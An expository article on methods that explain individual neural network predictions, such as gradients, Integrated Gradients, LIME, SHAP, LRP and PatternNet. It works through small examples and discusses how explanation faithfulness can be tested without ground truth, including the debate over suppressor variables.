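# Methods that explain individual neural network predictions: how they are classified and how they are tested without ground truth

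## What an explanation of one prediction is, and why its correctness is hard to check

An explanation of an individual prediction is an account of why a trained model gave a particular output for one input, such as why a network labelled this photograph "wolf". It does not cover how often the network labels wolves correctly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a doctor who receives a prediction of flu together with the symptoms behind it. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare that list with her medical knowledge before she acts.

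A neural network does not come with such a list. It transforms numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the weights in those layers, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labels of example data. Anyone with the network can inspect every weight, but they would learn almost nothing about a single case by reading the weights one by one. From about 2013, as networks of this type became the dominant approach to image recognition, researchers began to publish methods that compute an explanation from a trained network and one input.

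The same notation describes nearly all of these methods. An input x is a list of n numbers, called its features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, three per pixel. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For a fixed class, usually the predicted one, the network is a function f that takes n numbers and returns that class's score. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) defines an explanation map as a second function e that takes the same n numbers and returns n numbers, one for each feature. For images, software usually colours each pixel by its number to make a heatmap. Later literature often calls all such methods "feature attribution".

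### The standard methods

The simplest explanation map is the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each feature:

eᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is nonlinear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are given by the gradient. Backpropagation, which works layer by layer from output to input and is also used in training, computes all n slopes in the gradient in one pass.

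Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

eᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model this product is exactly what the feature adds to the score, which is the argument for using it. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that where 0 encodes black, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map, because every slope on the ball is multiplied by zero.

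Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, requires the user to choose a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". For images this could be a black picture, for text a vector of zeros. The method averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance each feature travels:

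eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The scores then add up to the difference between the two outputs, Σᵢ eᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, lets a reader treat the map as dividing that difference among the features.

SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Smilkov and colleagues observed that the slopes can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They therefore add random noise to the image m times and average the resulting gradients:

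e(x) = (1/m) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

Judging by eye, they preferred noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range, and saw little further change beyond 50 samples.

Occlusion uses no slopes at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. If S is a group of features and x∖S is the input with baseline values in place of S, the score of the group is

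e(S) = f(x) − f(x∖S)

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many such replacements at random and fits a simple model to the outcomes. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, runs the network on each altered image z, and looks for the patch weights w that minimise

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

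Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain. The function πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes altered images count for more when their distance D from the original is small. Limiting the number of non-zero weights keeps the result short enough to read.

Shapley values come from game theory. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one after another, note how much the score changes when feature i switches, and average that change over all n! possible orders. In one formula:

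eᵢ(x) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of other features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. Because n! is huge for an image, SHAP, the best-known family of methods built on Shapley values, relies largely on approximations. One must also choose how to handle the absent features, either by filling them in from a baseline or by averaging the output over inputs that share the features in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that averaging over reference values and conditioning on the observed features give the same result only when the features are statistically independent, which pixels and words are not.

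Other methods change the backward pass itself. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation differ from the gradient in how they treat the ReLU, the most common non-linear step in a network, which sets negative numbers to zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). Let u be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and R the number that reaches it from the layer above on the way back. The three methods pass the following down to the next layer:

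| Method | Value passed down through a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Gradient | R if u > 0, otherwise 0 |
| DeConvNet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | R if u > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus built DeConvNet to project a hidden layer's activity back onto the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to computing the gradient, except at the ReLU. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the ReLU masks of the two methods to create Guided Backpropagation, which produced sharper images. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that neither DeConvNet nor Guided Backpropagation can identify features that lower the score.

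Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, calls it relevance, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each share again, down to the input. One common rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢ w⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ w⁺ₖⱼ] · Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and w⁺ᵢⱼ is its weight to neuron j in the layer above, with negative weights set to zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. LRP has several other rules, and Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the whole family as a product of one matrix per layer, in which the choice of rule is the choice of matrix.

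Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), from *Grad-CAM* (2016), goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer. The output of that layer is a stack of small grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which records where in the image one learned visual feature occurs. Grad-CAM adds up the grids:

e(x) = ReLU(Σₖ ωₖ Aₖ)

with ωₖ the average of the slopes ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions in grid k. The resulting map is coarse, and software enlarges it to the size of the image.

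### A one-variable example

Sundararajan and colleagues criticise the gradient with a network so small that one can check everything by hand. It has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. The input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0.

At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 · 0 = 0. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation also give 0, because both zero out negative values passed back through a ReLU, and the value here is −1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives about 0.02, because roughly 2 percent of the noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the slope is 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and multiplies this average by the change in input to give 2 · ½ = 1. Occlusion replaces the 2 with a 0 and gives f(2) − f(0)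 = 1. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the same difference.

So some methods assign x no importance here, and others attribute the entire output to it. Both can be correct, because they answer different questions. Suppose x is the length of an applicant's repayment record in years and f is the part of her credit score that depends on it. If she wants to know whether another month of repayments would raise her score, 0 is correct, because it would not. If she wants to know how much her record added compared with having none, the correct answer is 1, the full point. This second answer depends on the baseline chosen for the comparison. Against a baseline of 1.5 years, both Integrated Gradients and occlusion return 0, since f(1.5) is already 1.

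Sundararajan and colleagues regard the gradient's zero as a defect. They propose an axiom called sensitivity, which requires a feature to receive a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Because the axiom concerns comparison with a baseline, it is not an objection to using the gradient to study small changes. Simonyan and colleagues read the gradient in roughly that way, as a guide to which pixels need the least change to affect the score most. The axiom does count against the common habit of reading a gradient heatmap as showing what mattered to the prediction, because the heatmap can omit the decisive feature when the network's response has levelled off.

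Methods can assign different scores even when the purpose and the baseline are agreed. Sundararajan and colleagues give another small example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller variable all along the path. Shapley values assign ½ to each variable. Occlusion assigns 1 to each, since resetting either variable to 0 reduces the output to 0, so its scores add up to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the first two results is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey go further and hold that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. A map that gave a positive score to a third variable that the function never uses would still be wrong on all of these views. But "correct"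 has a definite meaning only relative to a stated purpose, and researchers who classify methods by purpose distinguish explanations of a network's function, of the signal it detects, and of attribution in a narrower sense.

### The missing answer key

With one variable, a reader can draw the curve and see what each number describes, but nobody can do this with 150,528 inputs. Anyone who has the network can compute its output for any input, but there is no agreed way to condense such a function into n numbers. Wang and colleagues note that a prediction is a single number, so completeness gives only one equation for the n unknowns in an explanation map, and infinitely many maps satisfy it.

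We can grade a classifier by counting how often it reproduces a dataset's labels, but no dataset of ordinary photographs includes correct explanations to compare against. Smilkov and colleagues faced this problem when they considered why gradient maps look speckled. The speckles might be an artefact of fluctuating slopes, or the network might really depend on pixels scattered over the image, and they said that one cannot determine beforehand which is the case. They based SmoothGrad on the first hypothesis, gave some evidence for that hypothesis, and compared the maps by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly point out that when an explanation map looks wrong, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly revealed a flaw in the network.

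*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two things that "the correct explanation" could mean. The data ground truth consists of the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The model ground truth consists of the features that drive the given network's output, whether or not they should.

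The data ground truth and the model ground truth differ when a network learns a shortcut. Wang and colleagues mention a well-known case from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose a network's output depends only on the snow. The data ground truth lies on the animal, which determines whether "wolf" is the true label, but the model ground truth lies on the snow, because adding snow behind a husky makes the network output "wolf". An explanation map that highlights the muzzle therefore matches the data ground truth but misdescribes the network. A map that highlights the snow looks absurd but describes the network correctly, and a developer who sees it learns that the classifier will fail on a wolf in a summer meadow.

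High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the shortcut usually works on the test data too. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier (a support vector machine, an older type of model) to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94 percent accurate on messages held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those messages were in the atheism class.

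Zeiler and Fergus tried occlusion to test whether their network relied on the background. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network identified the breed for most positions of the grey square, but classified the photograph as "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. They concluded that the network did locate the objects, which is reasonable for the three images they show. But a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, and a network's output may fall for that reason alone.

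Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define model ground truth as the effect of such an intervention. The importance of a part S of the input x is f(x) − f(x∖S), the drop in output when S is removed. This is the occlusion formula, so using it as ground truth commits a test to one purpose, and the test will favour methods that compute something similar. On real data, removal is also not clearly defined, because the tester must put something in place of the missing part. The replacement can introduce artefacts, which is why Miró-Nicolau and colleagues work with synthetic data.

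### Human annotations as a reference

Many datasets include human annotations, which can be compared with an explanation but may not establish that it is correct. Image datasets come with boxes or outlines around the objects. In ERASER, a collection of text datasets that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2019, people marked the passages that support each label. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, keeps a catalogue of evaluation measures that includes the usual ways to score an explanation map against such annotations. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring features lie inside the box or among the marked words. Intersection over union divides the area that the map and annotation share by the total area they cover.

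Simonyan and colleagues derived object boxes from gradient maps and entered them in the localisation contest of ILSVRC-2013, a yearly image recognition competition. Their error was 46.4 percent against the winner's 29.9, although the training labels for their network named only what was in each picture, not where it was. The gradient evidently carries information about the position of objects, but a map that gives more accurate boxes does not necessarily explain the prediction better.

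The annotator marked what would justify the label to another person, without seeing the network. Agreement with her marks therefore measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect to see. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model does, and the two can conflict. For the snow network, a faithful map would highlight the snow and fail the pointing game on nearly every wolf, while a false map that highlighted the wolf would pass. Milder conflicts can occur even when the network isn't faulty. Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly on a leaf for which Integrated Gradients highlights part of the leaf, and they argue that an object's surroundings may contribute legitimately to a prediction. DFKI adds that a network can find valid evidence that the annotators did not think of.

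A map that looks right is as hard to interpret as one that looks wrong. A faithful method applied to a sound network would produce a map concentrated on the object, but a method that ignores the network and traces the outlines in the picture would produce a similar map. Some existing methods may behave this way. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Nie and colleagues that DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation recover the input image and do not reflect how the network decides.

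One response is to keep the annotations but test only on inputs that the network classifies correctly and with sufficient confidence. DFKI repeats this recommendation from Fan and colleagues, which assumes that a network that gets the answer right does so for the intended reason. The restriction removes inputs that confused the network, but it keeps every image of a wolf in snow, which the snow network classifies correctly and confidently because of the snow.

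Smilkov and colleagues use a somewhat better visual check. In a picture with a monkey and a spoon, they expect the map for "monkey" to concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" to concentrate on the spoon. A map that only traced outlines would fail this check because it would be the same for both classes. But the check still depends on a human expectation of what the network uses. If a network recognised spoons by the hand around them, a correct map would highlight the hand and fail the check.

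Researchers have therefore turned to indirect tests of faithfulness. They randomise a network's weights or training labels and check that the explanation map changes. They delete the features with the highest scores and measure how much the prediction worsens. They also create artificial data in which a chosen feature determines the correct answer, or build a network whose design determines the correct explanation. Benchmark suites combine several of these measures.

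## A two-variable linear model that separates function, signal and attribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) introduced the division of explanations into function, signal and attribution in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*. They argue that a method for explaining deep networks should at least work on a linear model, the simplest neural network. Their test case has two inputs, and they generate the data themselves, so they know which part of each input carries information about the output. They build on a 2014 brain imaging paper by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, which showed that a linear model can put large weights on measurements that are statistically unrelated to what it predicts.

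### The model and its weights

Each input x is a pair of numbers with two parts:

x = (1, 0)·y + (1, 1)·ε

The model has to recover y, a number between −1 and 1, from two variables, x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε, where ε is random noise independent of y. The signal is (1, 0)·y, the part of the input that carries the information about y, and its direction, (1, 0), is the pattern. The remaining part, (1, 1)·ε, is the distractor.

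*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this kind of model with a medical example. Suppose x₁ is the measured level of a substance that rises with a disease, but whose normal level differs between men and women. x₂ is the patient's sex, and the disease is equally common in both sexes. Sex alone therefore can't predict who is ill, but a model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex diagnoses better than one that uses only the measurement.

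A linear model computes w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. To return y for every input, it must pass on the signal at full strength and cancel the distractor:

w·(1, 0) = 1 and w·(1, 1) = 0

The condition on the signal gives w₁ = 1, and the condition on the distractor then gives w₂ = −1. The model therefore subtracts the second variable from the first, which gives (y + ε) − ε = y. Kindermans and colleagues call w the filter because it filters the distractor out of the data.

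Now take one input, with y = 0.5 and ε = 2, so that x = (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. The three families give these explanations:

| Family | Question | Answer for x = (2.5, 2) | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | What operation extracts the output from the input? | w = (1, −1) | Gradient |
| Signal | Which part of the input carries what the model detected? | s = (0.5, 0) | DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet |
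| Attribution | How much does each component of the signal contribute to the output? | w ⊙ s = (0.5, 0) | LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, Integrated Gradients, PatternAttribution |

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, here (1 · 0.5, −1 · 0). Deep Taylor decomposition is closely related to LRP and divides a neuron's output among its inputs relative to a reference point. Kindermans and colleagues propose the methods PatternNet and PatternAttribution.

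Signal and attribution have the same value here only because w₁ is 1. If the instrument for x₁ recorded y at double strength, making the pattern (2, 0), the weights would be (½, −½) and the signal would be (1, 0), but the attribution would still be (0.5, 0). The signal shows what there is to detect, in the units of the input, while the attribution is in the units of the output and its entries always add up to y.

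Some descriptions of the scheme call the third family "interaction" because it measures what function and signal produce together. The word is misleading in this field, where an interaction usually means a joint effect of two features that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The model x₁ − x₂ has a well-defined attribution but no such joint effect, since changing x₁ by one unit always changes the output by one unit, whatever x₂ is.

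### What the standard methods return

Gradient times input gives (1 · 2.5, −1 · 2) = (2.5, −2). With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give the same result, because the model is linear. The two numbers add up to the output of 0.5, so completeness holds. They differ from the attribution in the table because they include the distractor:

w ⊙ x = w ⊙ s + w ⊙ d = (0.5, 0) + (2, −2)

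The contributions 2 and −2 cancel when the model adds them, but an explanation map shows them separately. Kindermans and colleagues believe that such uncancelled contributions make heatmaps from the basic form of LRP look noisy.

A different baseline removes the discrepancy. The attribution (2.5, −2) comes from comparing the input with a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead (2, 2), the distractor in this input, Integrated Gradients returns (0.5, 0). This second baseline is the same input with the signal removed and the noise kept. Nobody can write it down for real data, because it changes with every input and requires knowing which part is noise.

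Not everyone accepts (0.5, 0) as the right answer. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) take w ⊙ x as the relevance of the inputs to a linear model, without arguing for it. By that definition (2.5, −2) is correct, and a method that returned (0.5, 0) would omit the contributions of 2 and −2 that cancel in the output.

DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation are meant to show the signal, but they differ from the gradient only at the ReLUs, and a linear model has none. They therefore return the filter direction (1, −1), which describes the function instead. The version of LRP that sets negative weights to zero does return the correct answer here, (0.5, 0), but only by luck. If the distractor lay along (1, −1), the weights would be (1, 1) and the input would be (2.5, −2). The rule would then have no negative weights to discard and would again give (2.5, −2). Kindermans and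 colleagues report that no earlier method for deep networks solves their example.

### Rotating the distractor

The weights depend on the distractor far more than one might expect. Keep the signal along (1, 0) and let the distractor point along (p, q), with q not zero. The two conditions become w₁ = 1 and p·w₁ + q·w₂ = 0, so

w = (1, −p/q)

A distractor along (2, 1) gives weights (1, −2), and one along (1, 2) gives (1, −½). For a distractor along (1, −1), the second weight is positive. In all these cases, the signal for y = 0.5 is still (0.5, 0). Someone who read the weights as importance would conclude that the second variable was twice as important as the first, that it was half as important, or that its effect had changed sign, although it never contained any information about y.

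Rotating the signal, by contrast, changes only the length and sign of the weight vector. With the distractor fixed along (1, 1), the weights must be a multiple of (1, −1) to cancel it. A signal along (1, 0) gives (1, −1), and one along (3, 1) gives (½, −½). Moving the signal entirely to the second variable, along (0, 1), gives (−1, 1), which only flips the sign of the first result. Finding the signal therefore requires the data as well as the weights.

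The argument depends on the noise being structured, meaning it affects several variables in a coordinated way. If each variable has independent noise of equal strength, no choice of weights can cancel it, and a model can only reduce it by averaging. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the smallest weight vector that recovers y then lies along the signal, so the filter and the pattern have the same direction. Experiments are needed to determine whether deep networks mostly cancel structured noise or mostly average independent noise.

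### Estimating the signal in a deep network

In the two-variable example, the signal is known because Kindermans and colleagues wrote the formula that produced the data. For photographs there is no such formula. Their solution is to treat each neuron as a small linear model of its own. Now x stands for the activities that a neuron receives from the layer below, w for its weights, and y = w·x for its output before the ReLU. The task is to split x into a signal s and a distractor d such that

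w·s = y and w·d = 0

These conditions do not determine a unique signal estimate. For any direction u where w·u is not zero, the estimate ŝ = u·y/(w·u) satisfies both. For x = (2.5, 2), the direction (0, 1) gives the estimate (0, −0.5) and leaves (2.5, 2.5) as the distractor. The direction (3, 1) gives (0.75, 0.25) and leaves (1.75, 1.75). Infinitely many other splits are also consistent with the weights and this input.

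What distinguishes the correct split is how it behaves over many inputs. If an estimator S(x) has captured the whole signal, the remainder x − S(x) should contain no information about y. Kindermans and colleagues turn this into a score:

ρ(S) = 1 − maxᵥ corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

The vector v is the linear readout that best recovers y from the remainder. If even this readout has zero correlation with y, then ρ = 1. An estimator that leaves the signal in the remainder scores close to 0.

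Explanation methods correspond to different estimators, though their designers often did not say so. The estimators give the following results in the example. The values of ρ assume that y and ε have equal variance.

| Estimator | Formula | Signal estimate | Attribution | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | S(x) = x | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | no remainder to test |
| Filter | S(x) = w·y/(w·w) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.55 |
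| Linear | S(x) = a·y | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |

The identity estimator treats the entire input as signal. In the deep Taylor framework it leads to the basic rule of LRP, which is the same as gradient times input in networks with only ReLUs and max-pooling. The filter estimator assumes that the signal varies in the direction of the weights, an assumption that DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation make implicitly.

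The linear estimator learns the direction a from data. For ρ to reach 1, the remainder must have zero covariance with y, which means cov[x, y] = cov[a·y, y] = a·σ²ᵧ, where σ²ᵧ is the variance of y. Hence

a = cov[x, y] / σ²ᵧ

In the example, x₁ = y + ε has covariance σ²ᵧ with y, and x₂ = ε has covariance 0, so a = (1, 0), which is the true pattern. The formula needs no labels, because y is the neuron's own output. The 2014 paper proposed the same formula for brain imaging, although Kindermans and colleagues derived it differently.

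The criterion penalises an estimator for leaving signal in the remainder but not for counting distractor as signal. The identity estimator, in the first row of the table, leaves no remainder and so satisfies the covariance condition trivially. This flaw does not matter when comparing estimators that are a fixed direction times y, because they cannot include independent noise, but ρ cannot show that such estimators are better than the identity.

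ReLUs make a further refinement necessary. A ReLU blocks a neuron's output when y is negative, so training only has to make the weights cancel the distractor for inputs with positive y. The distractor may look quite different on the other side. The two-component estimator therefore uses one direction, a₊, when y > 0 and another, a₋, otherwise. Write E₊ for an average over the inputs with y > 0 and E for an average over all inputs. Then

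a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]·E[y])

The direction a₋ has the same form, with averages over the remaining inputs. When the relation between x and y is linear, both directions equal the a of the linear estimator, so the two-component estimator also solves the example.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

PatternNet and PatternAttribution run backpropagation with substitute weights. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the value passed back to a neuron by the neuron's weights, w. PatternNet multiplies it by a₊ instead, which projects an estimate of the signal back to the pixels. PatternAttribution multiplies it by w ⊙ a₊, which produces a heatmap of contributions. Both methods handle ReLUs the same way ordinary backpropagation does.

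The directions have to be learned once per network. This took Kindermans and colleagues three to four hours on four graphics processors for an ImageNet network. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) report less than an hour on one processor in *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, which presents a software library containing the reference implementation. After that, each explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient.

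Kindermans and colleagues tested their estimators on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense layers, pretrained on ImageNet. They learned the signal directions on half of the training images and the readouts v on the other half, then measured ρ on the 50,000 validation images. Random directions removed almost none of the correlation. The filter estimator removed some in the first layer but did little better than random directions in higher layers. The linear and two-component estimators did much better throughout. They were about equal in all but one of the convolutional layers. In the dense layers, the two-component estimator was best, while the linear estimator left considerable correlation.

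The filter estimator's poor score answers the question about structured noise for at least one network. VGG-16 does not mostly average independent noise. If it did, its weights would lie along the signal and the estimator would have scored well.

The other experiment tested the whole network. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and added up the attribution in each patch. They then replaced the patches one at a time with their mean colour, starting with the highest-scoring. If the heatmap is good, the network's confidence in its original prediction should fall quickly. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with the two-component estimator, followed by the identity, the filter, the linear estimator and finally a random order.

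The linear estimator therefore scores far better than the filter on ρ, but its heatmaps are worse at finding the patches that matter to the prediction. Its weakness in the dense layers may be responsible, because the backward pass goes through those three layers first and an error there affects everything further down. That explanation is a conjecture, but the result does show that a good score for individual neurons does not guarantee a good heatmap for the network.

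The image test can also conflict with the attribution that this theory treats as correct. Take the two-variable model with y = 0.5 and ε = −2, so that x = (−1.5, −2), and suppose that both variables average 0. Replacing x₂ with its average lowers the output from 0.5 to −1.5, whereas replacing x₁ raises it to 2. By the standard of the image test, x₂ therefore supports the output. But the attribution that Kindermans and colleagues regard as correct is (0.5, 0), and a tester following it would delete x₁ first. PatternAttribution's success on VGG-16 shows that its heatmaps locate regions to which the network is sensitive, but not that they separate signal from distractor.

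Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem. When they replaced the weights of a network's last layer with random numbers, the PatternAttribution map kept its shape and only changed sign, even though the last layer determines which class the network predicts. For PatternNet, they trace the problem to the formula for the pattern, in which the direction a is proportional to the covariance matrix of the inputs times w. Multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix turns it towards the direction in which the data vary most, so the learned patterns within a layer point in similar directions. After several layers, the backward pass produces nearly the same map whatever output it started from. They could not prove the same for PatternAttribution, which also multiplies by the weights, but their measurements suggest that it behaves the same way.

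Sixt and colleagues allow that such convergence may even be desirable for PatternNet if there is one signal direction to recover. That argument applies to the two-variable model, where every input has the same pattern and only its strength y varies, but not to a network with a thousand classes. A user who asks why such a network predicted "cat" needs a map that would have been different for "dog".

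### Whether the score of the second variable is a mistake

Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target, but a model predicts better with it because it cancels noise in another variable. The gradient gives x₂ a score of −1, and gradient times input gives it −2. Researchers disagree about whether nonzero scores for suppressor variables are errors.

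Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, count them as false positives. They judge explanation methods by the statistical association property, which a method has if a non-zero score always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ is not independent of y

Under this property, a method must give a score of zero to every unassociated feature. It may also give zero to an associated feature, since a model need not use everything that is informative.

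Most of the standard methods lack this property, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, showed by calculation. They generalised the example so that the two variables have noise of standard deviation s₁ and s₂ with correlation c. Only x₁ depends on the class. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

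w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can be many times larger than the informative variable's weight if s₂ is small. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give x₂ a non-zero score, while the pattern gives it zero. A test that deletes features would not expose this mistake, because setting w₂ to zero raises the expected squared error by α²c²s₁², where the constant α scales the weights to length 1, and x₂ would therefore appear important.

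Haufe and colleagues consider this harmful because people act on explanations. A doctor who sees that a model relies on the patient's sex may conclude that sex is a risk factor. Another doctor, who knows that it isn't one, may reject a model that works perfectly. In hiring, a weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from other variables, which would be closer to what an auditor wants. A scientist looking for new causes of a disease would pursue a variable unrelated to it.

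The opposing view is that the model does use x₂. Its weight is as large as that of x₁, and if the sensor for x₂ fails and reports 0, the output for the input above jumps from 0.5 to 2.5. An engineer who deleted the variable because an explanation scored it zero would ruin the model. On this view, the score of −2 correctly describes the function, and readers who take it for a statement about disease are misreading it.

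The two positions impose incompatible requirements, so the conflict is not only about different uses. The input (2.5, 2) and the baseline (2.5, 0) differ only in x₂, and the model's outputs for them are 0.5 and 2.5. The sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues therefore requires a non-zero score for x₂, while the statistical association property requires a score of zero. No method can satisfy both on this model, although Haufe and colleagues themselves describe axioms such as sensitivity as "meaningful sanity checks".

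The conflict arises because changing x₂ can mean two things. One can edit its value in the input and leave x₁ alone, in which case the output changes by the same amount. Or one can change the real-world noise that x₂ records, which changes x₁ by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged. Haufe and colleagues rely on the second reading when they question whether a model whose output is independent of x₂ can be said to base its decision on x₂. Wilming and colleagues similarly argued in 2021 that correlated features cannot be manipulated independently, so an analysis that varies them separately describes inputs the model would never receive. But such inputs do occur when a sensor breaks or someone enters false data, and then the first reading is the relevant one.

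Shapley values that condition on the observed features respect the correlation between the variables, but they still give the suppressor a nonzero score, so they don't escape the dilemma. If y and ε are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, the expected output is 0 given only x₂ = 2, 1.25 given only x₁ = 2.5, and 0.5 given both. Adding x₂ first therefore leaves the expectation unchanged, while adding it second corrects the estimate from x₁ by −0.75, as a suppressor does. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, −0.375.

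Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of the features the model uses. Wilming and colleagues accepted in 2021 that such a list can also help with debugging. Haufe and colleagues object that designers of methods rarely state which question a score is meant to answer.

Given these concessions, the score of x₂ is wrong as a claim about the data but right as a claim about the function. The stronger objection to the standard methods is that they can give the same scores to a suppressor and an informative variable. Suppose a different model has the same weights (1, −1), but its two inputs are independent and each carries its own information about the target. For the same input, its gradient and gradient times input are the same as before, although x₂ is now informative. The pattern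 has the reverse weakness, since its zero for x₂ hides that the model will fail if x₂ does. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both kinds of analysis select. Showing the two results together would be more informative, because a feature with a large weight and a zero pattern is then recognisable as a suppressor.

In a 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images of 8 by 8 pixels. A class-dependent pattern occupied the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor occupied the upper left and upper right. At the highest signal strength, PatternNet and PatternAttribution separated the class-dependent pixels from the rest almost perfectly, while LIME levelled off at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LRP gave the lower left corner, which contained only signal, much less importance than the upper right, which contained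 only distractor. However, the benchmark defines the pattern as the correct answer, which gives methods that estimate the pattern an advantage. Someone who wanted to know the function would interpret the ranking differently. Wilming and colleagues also say that the influence of suppressors is hard to estimate in real applications and may vary widely between them.

### PatternLocal

The pattern formula assumes one linear relation for the whole dataset, which a deep network does not have. PatternNet and PatternAttribution deal with this neuron by neuron, but both have done poorly on tests with non-linear suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, instead apply the formula to the neighbourhood of a single input. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

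1. Fit a linear approximation with weights w to the network around the input, using LIME, a variant of SHAP or the gradient.
2. Take real training examples x, weight each by its closeness to the input, and compute the approximation's output ỹ = w·x for each.
3. Compute how each feature varies with that output, a = cov[x, ỹ] / (var[ỹ] + λ), with covariance and variance taken over the weighted examples.

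The constant λ keeps the result stable when there are few examples nearby. Apart from λ, the last step is the linear estimator restricted to a neighbourhood. It uses ỹ instead of the true label because fitting to the true label would explain the task rather than the network.

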